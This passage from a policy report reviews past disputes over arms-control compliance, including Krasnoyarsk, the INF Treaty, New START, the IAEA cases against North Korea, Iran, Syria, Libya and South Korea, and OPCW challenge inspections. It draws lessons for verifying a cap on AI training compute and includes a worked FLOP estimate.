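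The commission achieved very little in this case. Soviet officials repeated the space-tracking story for years, although a defence adviser named Katayev had admitted in an internal memo of December 1986 that the radar violated the treaty. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has released the memo.

Private talks at a higher level were more useful. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Secretary of State George Shultz, describes several ways for the Soviets to back down. For example, they could dismantle the radar and reuse part of the investment while both governments issued a statement about the treaty. But the public argument had made compromise harder. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* called the dispute a matter of "face", with the Americans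 determined to get an admission that the Soviets refused to give.

American pressure eventually worked, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leadership that wanted to reach an agreement on strategic weapons and preserve the ABM Treaty. It is hard to say whether the same pressure would have worked on Gorbachev's predecessors.

Withholding evidence probably did the United States little harm in this case, because anyone with a map could compare the radar's location with the treaty. But the United States also withheld an explanation that made the radar less alarming. In June 1986 the CIA concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in the Soviet early-warning system, and that the Soviets had chosen the site to save money and be near transport. That was still a violation, but it was not preparation for a nationwide missile defence. The CIA's paper stayed secret until 2000. Meanwhile, the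 radar had helped Reagan argue for an American missile-defence programme, as The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* pointed out in 1989.

The Soviet counter-charge had some substance, though even if it was correct, it would not have made the Soviet Union's own violation legal. The United States was replacing old radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with much more capable ones, and both sites were outside American territory. Washington argued that the treaty restricted only future radars and allowed it to modernise existing ones. Moscow replied that these were effectively new radars. An internal Soviet paper in the National Security Archive, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, makes the same complaint about Thule, so the complaint was not meant only for foreign audiences.

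The Soviet Union gave more access to its sites while the dispute continued. The 1987 tour was highly unusual for a secret military installation, and regular on-site inspections began the following year under the INF Treaty. Those inspections resulted from separate negotiations and Gorbachev's broader change of policy, so the radar complaint contributed little to them.

### The missile that Washington did not name

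The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained how Russia had developed one in a way that was hard to detect. Russian engineers first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. They then flew the same missile from a mobile launcher, keeping the distance below 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could look legal on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

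- **2008 to 2011, detection:** American officials believe development began in 2008. The Obama administration first briefed Congress on its concerns in late 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), which does research for Congress.
- **May 2013, private complaint:** American officials raised the missile with Russia.
- **January 2014:** They told their NATO allies.
- **July 2014, public charge:** President Barack Obama wrote to President Vladimir Putin, and the State Department announced that Russia was violating the treaty. It did not name the missile or describe the evidence.
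- **October 2016:** The United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, which had not met for 13 years.
- **Late 2017:** American officials published the missile's Russian name, 9M729.
- **4 December 2018:** The United States declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. NATO's foreign ministers agreed that the missile violated the treaty.
- **January 2019, reply:** Russian officers displayed what they said was the missile's container and gave its range as 480 kilometres.
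- **1 February 2019:** Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would withdraw in six months.
- **2 August 2019, outcome:** The treaty ended.

American officials tried hard to settle the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile in private. The U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists more than 30 engagements with Russian officials since 2013. Technical experts also met six times, according to an American defence of the U.S. withdrawal from the treaty in The Moscow Times (2019). Russia deployed the missile anyway, moving a battalion from a test range to an operational base in December 2016, three and a half years after the first private complaint, according to CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*.

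Because the Americans withheld detail, Russia could complain that they had given no evidence, and for more than four years it denied that the missile existed. It acknowledged the missile in 2017, the year the Americans publicly named it, and argued instead about its range. Naming the missile therefore made one denial harder to maintain, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance.

NATO allies were slow to conclude that Russia had violated the treaty. In July 2018, four and a half years after the first American briefing, their leaders said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment" because Russia had given no credible answer. They did not reach a firm conclusion until December. The allies may have delayed partly because they were reluctant to lose the treaty, but they also had little public evidence to show their voters.

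American intelligence agencies had reasons to be careful. Describing the missile tests early could have shown Russia which launches the agencies had observed and how accurately they could measure them. The evidence also seems to have been weaker at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggested in 2014 that agencies had either disagreed for years about what the missile could do or had only recently seen a flight long enough to violate the treaty. An accusation in 2011 might have been wrong, or at least premature.

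Russia made three counter-charges. It said that American target missiles, used to test missile defences, were themselves banned by the treaty, and that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. It also said that the launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania, and at another planned for Poland, could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

The complaint about launchers was the most serious, because American warships fire Tomahawks from a very similar launcher. The United States answered that the land-based version lacked the necessary software and equipment, and that it had never tested a cruise missile from it. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a Tomahawk on land from a launcher of the same family. The launch made Russia's worry look more reasonable, though it did not show that the Romanian site could fire Tomahawks.

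Inspectors could not settle either side's complaint because the INF Treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001, and the dispute did not revive them. Russia's 2019 display of a missile container was a poor substitute, since nobody can determine a missile's range by looking at its container.

### New START and the missing inspections

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range weapons and allowed each to carry out 18 inspections a year. By February 2023, the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a summary in an international-law journal.

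- **March 2020:** Both governments paused inspections because of COVID-19.
- **August 2022, detection:** The United States announced an inspection. Russia immediately exempted all its facilities.
- **28 November 2022:** Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission a day before it was due to begin, according to Bugos (2022), in *Russia Delays Meeting on New START*. It later refused to set a new date.
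- **31 January 2023, public charge:** The State Department told Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance.
- **8 February 2023, reply:** Russia rejected the finding and accused the United States of violations.
- **21 February 2023:** Putin suspended Russia's participation.
- **March to June 2023:** The United States withheld its own data, notifications and access in response.
- **22 September 2025:** Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year after it expired.
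- **5 February 2026, outcome:** The treaty expired. The United States had not formally answered the offer.

The State Department based its finding on the refused inspections and the cancelled meeting, which Russia could hardly deny. Russia defended itself by arguing that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States, and that the treaty let it exempt facilities temporarily. The State Department replied that Russian inspectors had visas and air routes, and that the exemption applied to particular sites with particular problems, not to a country's entire arsenal.

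The department was more cautious about the number of warheads. Russia had last declared 1,549, one below the limit, and without inspections the Americans could not check whether Russia had briefly exceeded it. The department called this a serious concern but did not call it a violation.

Allies accepted the New START charge quickly because it did not depend on secret evidence. NATO governments endorsed it on 3 February, three days after the report to Congress, in the *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the New START Treaty* (2023). They had taken almost five years to endorse the INF accusation. An AI agreement could gain the same advantage by making it a violation to refuse an inspection.

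Private talks produced no visible results. In its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia had first answered the American allegations through diplomatic channels, and had responded publicly only because Washington had gone public. The suspension followed three weeks later, but publicity may not have provoked it. Russia had already stopped the inspections and refused to meet, and its main grievance was American support for Ukraine.

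The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted as nuclear weapons systems under New START. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) explains that Russia said it could not confirm that the conversions followed the treaty, while the State Department said it had exhibited the converted equipment and that Russia could examine it. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the most the treaty allowed. If all 97 converted items had counted, it would have had 897.

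Russia's legal case for suspending New START was weaker. It accused the United States of a material breach and also relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The treaty's American negotiators replied that New START had no provision for suspension. The convention can allow suspension even without such a provision, but a country can't use Article 62 if it caused the change by breaking an obligation to the other party. Russia would have had difficulty arguing that its invasion of Ukraine was not such a violation.

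The United States responded to Russia's violations of New START with countermeasures rather than declaring the treaty over. Countermeasures are temporary refusals to perform one's own obligations, meant to persuade the other side to resume performing theirs, and they have to be proportionate and reversible. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes how much information each country stopped providing.

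| Type of information | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas from June 2023 |
| Twice-yearly data on nuclear forces | Missed the March 2023 update | Withheld its update, but published the main totals in May |
| Status and location of missiles | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Data from missile test flights | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Provided none |
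| Advance notice of launches | Promised to continue | Continued, under an older agreement |

Inspections eventually stopped, and each step made it harder for the two countries to check each other. The American measures did not bring Russia back into compliance. The limits on weapons lasted longer than the checks. Russia promised to respect the limits, and in the weeks after it suspended New START, the Pentagon saw no change in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*.

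The restraint did not end immediately when the treaty expired. On 11 February 2026, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). But without inspections or data exchanges, each country has to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

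### A disputed nuclear test in China

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's senior arms-control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. In the official text (DiNanno, 2026, in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*), he also accuses China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons. He gives no yield for the 2020 explosion and cites no evidence.

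The new charge was much stronger than the State Department's language in 2019, when the department expressed "concerns" and said China had "probably" carried out nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments. China called the charge groundless and said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own testing. President Trump had announced plans to resume testing a few months earlier.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of sensors, responded the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 11 February a Chinese ambassador cited this statement to refute the accusation.

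In the second CTBTO (2026) statement, on 17 February, Floyd said the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak to determine the cause from that data alone. The two statements are consistent, but the first had given China a stronger denial than the data could support.

The network is designed to identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a National Academies study saying that decoupling in rock can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 500-tonne test could then look like one of 12.5 to 25 tonnes, far below what the network can reliably identify. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR also found a small signal from the region.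 It said the signal could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American charge.

An on-site inspection might resolve the question, but the test-ban treaty provides for inspections only once it is in force. Nine of the countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Because the treaty is not in force, the United States also can't formally accuse China of a material breach.

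No other government had confirmed the accusation that China violated the nuclear test moratorium by 17 February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). In September, Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that American and Chinese officials were in confidential talks about it. The Americans had proposed radiation and seismic sensors to monitor future activity, and another round of talks was due in October. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect muffled nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

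## What happened when international inspectors found a violation?

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let IAEA inspectors check that they are not using nuclear material to make weapons, a system called safeguards. The agency's governing board has the authority to decide whether a country has complied, which nobody had when Washington and Moscow accused each other of breaking treaties.

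Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, counted eight countries that IAEA staff had reported to the agency's board for violations. The board found six of them non-compliant: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria. It made no such finding against South Korea or Egypt. The number of countries found non-compliant was still six in 2022, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. The board made a second finding against Iran in June 2025.

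### From an inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, lays down the procedure:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries.
3. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the country to correct it immediately.
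4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Board can make a finding by a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. But its own penalties are mild, such as cutting off technical aid. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Findlay shows that people can stop or delay a case at every stage, even though the Statute uses the word "shall" throughout, as if each step would follow automatically from the one before. An inspector who notices a mismatch first asks the plant's operator to explain it. If that fails, the safeguards department contacts the government, and the head of the department decides whether the matter is serious enough for the Director General. The Director General may then summon the ambassador, visit the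 capital or brief the Board orally before putting anything in writing. Handling the matter informally at first gives a government time to correct an honest mistake without public embarrassment, or to prepare a false explanation.

Countries' safeguards agreements give the Board more freedom than the Statute does. Under the standard agreement, the Board "may" report a country if the agency can't verify that nuclear material has stayed out of weapons. The Board can therefore report a country without proving that anyone diverted material, but it can choose not to report it. Governments have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance. The agency's glossary defines it circularly, as a violation of a safeguards agreement.

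Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department until 2005, thinks this leaves too much room for delay. In a 2018 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that the agency must refer non-compliance to the Security Council "without undue delay". Goldschmidt (2010), in *Safeguards Noncompliance*, had already called the international response to such cases the weakest link in the system. In 2008, also for Carnegie, he proposed that the Council pass a general resolution in advance, before members knew whose ally it would affect. The resolution would give inspectors temporary extra powers in any country that the Board found non-compliant and that did not fully cooperate.

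The Council has not passed such a resolution, perhaps because its permanent members don't want to commit to acting against their friends. Findlay doubts that any definition or automatic rule could settle the ambiguous cases, and wants the agency to keep some room for diplomacy. The record partly supports both positions.

### North Korea and 60 grams of plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but did not accept inspections until April 1992, almost five years after its deadline. It told inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors took samples to check. Plutonium contains an isotope that decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when someone separated it. The dates did not match the declaration, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium at least once more than it admitted.

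The first mismatch was only 60 grams, and the agency did not formally treat anything under 100 grams as a discrepancy. One of the inspectors, Olli Heinonen, wanted to tell Director General Hans Blix anyway, because the North Koreans had been evasive and he strongly suspected that they had more. After some argument, the staff told Blix, who would not have heard about the case if they had applied the threshold strictly.

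Blix first asked for "visits" to two suspected waste sites, a word he chose because it sounded less threatening. When North Korea refused, he demanded a special inspection, which lets the agency go beyond the places a country has declared. The Board had reaffirmed this power a year earlier, after the discoveries in Iraq. At a closed meeting on 22 February 1993, American officials showed the Board satellite images of a trench running from North Korea's plutonium laboratory to a buried waste tank. It was the first time a government had shared intelligence with the Board. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake, but the Board unanimously backed the inspection.

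On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. On 1 April, ten months after the first inspection began, the Board found it non-compliant by 28 votes to 2 and reported it to the Security Council. The Council issued a mild statement, and in May it passed a resolution that only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China opposed anything stronger. It did not impose sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than 13 years after the Board's report.

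The inspectors' access got worse. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty in June 1993, but a year later it unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that frustrated the inspectors' efforts to reconstruct the reactor's history. After the Board cut most of North Korea's technical aid, the country left the agency within three days. Under a deal with the United States that October, inspectors stayed to confirm the main nuclear sites remained shut, but never resolved the original discrepancy. North Korea expelled them in December 2002, readmitted them in 2007, and expelled them again in 2009, and they have not returned since.

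The Board acted quickly on North Korea, as Goldschmidt would want, but got neither the special inspection nor prompt sanctions. Acting more slowly might not have worked any better, since North Korea had refused the inspection before the Board found it non-compliant.

### Iran and the word "non-compliance"

On 14 August 2002, an Iranian opposition group told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had been hinting to the IAEA about undeclared work since the early 1990s, and the United States had reportedly briefed it about these sites. Findlay thinks the agency could act this time because the allegations were specific and public.

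Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and confirmed that it was a uranium enrichment plant, which could make fuel for reactors or, with further enrichment, for bombs. Iran replied that it did not have to declare the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. That was a reasonable reading of the rule it had accepted at the time. But inspectors also discovered that Iran had not reported importing uranium and experimenting with it, which was harder to defend. In November, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported that Iran had concealed many of its activities and committed "breaches" of its safeguards agreement.

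ElBaradei avoided the word "non-compliance". Under the Statute, a finding of non-compliance was supposed to lead to a report to the Security Council. American officials wanted that report quickly, but France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and wanted more time. The agency's lawyers advised ElBaradei that "breach", "failure to comply" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing, and that he could choose among them. He feared that too much pressure would drive Iran out of the treaty, as had just happened with North Korea.

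Australia argued that avoiding the word let politics into what should have been a technical report. Findlay defends ElBaradei's choice because it left a political decision to the governments on the Board. Findlay's view seems better, as long as the staff report the facts in full. ElBaradei reported them at length, but he also wrote that there was "no evidence" so far of a link to a weapons programme. This infuriated American officials, who thought it dismissed his own inspectors' findings.

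Waiting to report Iran to the Security Council brought some benefits. In October 2003 Iran promised to suspend enrichment and to apply an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. It renewed the suspension in November 2004 on condition that the three European governments would not support reporting it to the Council. Inspectors used the wider access to learn a great deal about Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran continued some enrichment-related work, and in August 2005, under a new president, it resumed converting uranium into the gas that enrichment plants use.

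On 24 September 2005, more than three years after the press conference, the Board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. It waited until February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council. Two days later, Iran announced that it would stop applying the additional protocol, though inspectors kept their basic access to declared sites. The threat of a report had helped the Europeans bargain with Iran, and they lost that leverage once the Board made the report.

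On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA about a second secret enrichment plant, Fordow. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders made it public and said that their intelligence services had been watching the site. Iran again relied on the 180-day rule. In 2003 it had accepted a stricter rule that required it to declare a plant as soon as it decided to build one, but it renounced that rule in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains that a country can't change these rules on its own.

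The Board called Iran's silence about Fordow "inconsistent with" its obligations but made no new finding of non-compliance. Earlier that year, the agency's legal adviser had thought it difficult to conclude that Iran's similar refusal to provide designs for other facilities alone amounted to non-compliance. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* objected that the Statute makes reporting to the Security Council mandatory. That is true once the Board has found a country non-compliant, but the Board can avoid the duty by using a milder phrase.

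### Syria's bombed reactor

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert near Deir ez-Zor. Israel did not explain the attack. American officials believed the building was a nearly finished reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help, but they did not brief the IAEA until April 2008. They later said they had worried that publicity might push Syria to retaliate. ElBaradei criticised Israel for bombing the site before inspectors could see it and the United States for withholding its evidence.

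By then Syria had cleared the rubble and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the uranium must have come from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused further visits to the site and access to three other places that might have been connected to it.

Inspectors had to rely on satellite images, records of Syria's purchases and a few samples. In May 2011, Director General Yukiya Amano concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, more than three years after the American briefing, the Board found Syria non-compliant by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. The Council took no action because Russia and China opposed it.

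An inspection before the bombing could have settled the question within days if Syria had allowed it. The agency could have demanded a special inspection afterwards but never did, perhaps because North Korea's refusal of one had ended so badly. Access improved only after rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024. The new government agreed to cooperate, and in September 2025 the agency reported that it had found uranium particles at one of the three other sites.

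### South Korea and Libya report themselves

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000, some of it to nearly weapons grade. They had also separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government admitted this while preparing its first declaration under an additional protocol, which would let inspectors look more closely at the laboratories. The agency also had samples from 1997 that pointed to the plutonium work. South Korea confessed when discovery was becoming more likely, as the self-reporting model described earlier predicts.

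ElBaradei called South Korea's failure to report the work a matter of "serious concern". In November the Board's chair repeated that phrase, but noted that the quantities were small and that South Korea had cooperated. The Board did not find the country non-compliant or report it to the Security Council, and inspectors kept their access.

The Board treated Libya differently. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. The two governments had not told the IAEA and planned to fly Libya's equipment out of the country. ElBaradei insisted that inspectors first measure, sample and seal it, because it was their evidence. In March 2004 the Board found Libya non-compliant but reported it to the Security Council only "for information purposes". It had first used this formula in 1992, when Romania's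 new government revealed violations by the old communist one.

This formula puts the violation on record without asking for punishment, so other countries can see that the Board applied the rules, and a country that confesses has less to fear. The Board could have used it for South Korea too. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt criticises the Board's inconsistent treatment of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt. Libya had bought enrichment equipment and a bomb design, so it deserved a harsher response than South Korea. But sparing South Korea, an American ally, altogether made it easy for Iran to allege double standards.

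### Iran since June 2025

The second finding against Iran began with traces of uranium that inspectors detected from 2019 onwards at places Iran had not declared. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had publicly named one of these places in 2018. Iran maintained that the agency was relying on false documents from Israel. Between 2020 and 2024 the Board passed five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate, but none found it non-compliant. In the last, the Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi for a full assessment. Grossi delivered it on 31 May 2025, and told the Board in June that Iran had often failed to give credible answers and had tried to clean up the sites.

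On 12 June the Board found Iran non-compliant by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and left the timing and content of the report open, according to the sponsors' statement published by the UK government (2025). The sponsors said they wanted to give Iran a final opportunity to cooperate. Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June.

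Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the visit never took place. The United States joined the attack on 21 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Later that month, France, Germany and Britain restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 nuclear deal had lifted.

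The three European governments used a clause in the deal known as "snapback", which prevents a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Once one of the parties complained of a serious violation, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so ensure that sanctions returned. Iran, Russia and China argue that the three governments had no right to use the clause because they had not kept their own side of the deal.

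By 19 November, inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged, according to Grossi's statement to the Board (IAEA 2025). The next day the Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency then stopped almost all its remaining inspections.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. In late October, Russia and China tried to keep the subject off the Council's agenda but lost by 11 votes to 2, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. They could not veto that decision because it was procedural, but they can veto new sanctions,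 and Indian Defense News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Presses Iran For Immediate Access To Nuclear Sites* (2026) describes a broad expectation that they would.

In mid-November, Grossi reported that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other Iranian facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the first attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The agency doesn't know what has happened to that uranium. Grossi said he could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons, which is different from concluding that Iran had diverted it. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met,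 the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

### Did the 2025 finding matter to the attack?

Iranian officials accused Grossi of preparing the ground for the war with a biased report. They said the Western governments had used the report to obtain the finding. Russia also blamed the countries that had sponsored the resolution. On this view, the finding gave Israel a respectable justification for the attack at a useful moment, even if it did not cause the attack.

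Grossi replied that nobody could seriously believe an IAEA report had started the war, and that little in the report was new. He said inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. Netanyahu justified the attack by citing Israeli intelligence that Iran was moving towards a weapon.

The order of events is weak evidence that the Board's finding led Israel to attack Iran. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had originally planned to attack in April 2025, before Grossi finished his report. President Trump's 60-day period for nuclear talks with Iran also ended in the same week as the Board's vote, which could also explain the timing. The finding may still have helped Israel defend the attack to other governments, but no public evidence shows that Israel would have held back without it.

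Iran's loss of trust in the agency did damage whether or not the accusation was fair. Iranian officials cited the agency's conduct when they suspended cooperation over a war that the inspectors had not chosen.

### Why nobody demands a chemical-weapons inspection

The draft AI treaty described earlier would let countries demand challenge inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention contains the best-known version. Any member of the convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country cannot refuse. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote against it within 12 hours.

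No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is publicly known to have demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention without demanding one. Members did not demand one in Syria even after a UN-backed investigation blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017. They relied instead on special OPCW missions that Syria had agreed to admit.

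An accuser has several reasons to hesitate:

- **Inspectors might find nothing.** The accused country would claim that they had cleared it, even if it had merely moved the evidence. The Executive Council could also consider whether the accuser had abused its right and should pay some of the cost.
- **The request could expose a source.** The accuser has to name the site and describe its concern, which may tell the other side who talked.
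- **The accused could retaliate.** It might demand an inspection of the accuser's military bases or chemical companies. The United States passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which weakens its position in demanding one from anybody else.
- **Milder options exist.** Members can ask for an explanation, hold private talks or invite technical experts. A challenge inspection looks hostile by comparison, and more so with every year that nobody uses one.

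Challenge inspections might still have deterred some violations, though nobody can count them. The Syrian case shows that they did not deter a determined government.

A challenge inspection can take about five days to reach the site. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. Chemical traces can survive a clean-up of that length, but a developer could delete the logs of a forbidden training run in minutes. A challenge inspection of a data centre would therefore need either much faster access or records that the operator could not alter.

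### Comparing the cases

Inspectors' later access seems to have depended more on whether the government had decided to cooperate than on how quickly the Board acted or which words it chose. Libya and South Korea came forward themselves, and the Board dealt with each case within about three months. When governments were unwilling, the Board took between ten months and more than five years to make a finding, and none of those findings restored access. Findlay similarly warned in 2015 that even excellent reporting could not prevent a crisis if Iran chose to test the limits.

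The delays would be a serious problem for an AI agreement. The Board needed ten months for North Korea, more than eight times as long as 100,000 H100 chips would take to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run.

| Case | Who discovered it | Who disclosed it | Delay | Official wording | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | IAEA inspectors, with American satellite images | The IAEA, to the Security Council | 10 months from first inspection to finding | "Non-compliance" | Partial until 2002, again in 2007–09, none since |
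| Iran, 2002–06 | Foreign intelligence and an opposition group | The opposition group | 3 years 1 month to finding; 4 more months to the Security Council | "Breaches", then "non-compliance" | Wider access ended in 2006; basic access continued |
| Libya, 2003–04 | British and American intelligence | Libya | Under 3 months to finding | "Non-compliance", reported for information | Full cooperation |
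| South Korea, 2004 | South Korea; earlier IAEA samples gave hints | South Korea, to the IAEA | 3 months to the Board's response | "Serious concern"; no finding | Continued |
| Syria, 2007–11 | Israeli and American intelligence | The United States, after the bombing | 3 years 1 month from American briefing to finding | "Non-compliance" | One visit to the site in 2008; better after the government fell in 2024 |
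| Iran's Fordow plant, 2009 | American, British and French intelligence | Iran privately, then the three governments publicly | 2 months to the Board's response | "Inconsistent with" obligations; no finding | Inspectors admitted the next month |
| Iran, 2019–26 | IAEA inspectors, partly following Israeli leads | Israel named one site; the IAEA reported the traces | Over 5 years to finding; 15 more months to the Security Council | "Non-compliance" | Almost none since February 2026 |

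## How should a suspected training breach be timed and worded?

Chemists could work out when North Korea had separated its plutonium because the material decays at a known rate, but a trained AI model offers no such clue. Its weights show how many parameters it has, but not how many operations the training took. Investigators depend on logs, power records, chip counts and staff, and some of that evidence may last only weeks. Meanwhile, the developer can copy the model or train the next one. Investigators may lose the evidence if they wait, but they may accuse an honest company if they speak too soon.

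### An illustrative case

Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP, and a company declares a run of 8 × 10^25. An auditor learns from the data centre's records that 100,000 H100 chips worked on the run for 40 days. The auditor doesn't know their utilisation and assumes 35%, which gives:

100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (3.46 × 10^6) ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The auditor thinks this estimate could be wrong by 30% either way, so the true figure lies between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^26. Part of that range is below the cap, so the evidence does not yet prove a breach. If every value in the range is equally likely, the chance that the run exceeded the cap is about 78%. Even the bottom of the range is slightly above the declared figure, so the auditor has stronger evidence that the declaration is wrong than that the company broke the cap.

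In this example, all the uncertainty comes from utilisation.

| Actual utilisation | Size of the run (FLOP) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.8 × 10^26 | The declaration is correct |
| 29% | 1.0 × 10^26 | The run is exactly at the cap |
| 35% | 1.2 × 10^26 | The auditor's best estimate is correct |
| 45.5% | 1.56 × 10^26 | The run is well over the cap |

Unclear counting rules could also explain the gap. If pretraining took 8 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10^25, both figures are correct. Reinforcement learning used to take too little compute to cause a gap like this. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimated that the compute used to train models to reason was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

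The auditor's method might also be biased. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. This auditor has better records than most outsiders, but if its method overestimates by 20%, the company stopped exactly at the cap. An inspectorate should test its method on runs of known size before using it to accuse anyone.

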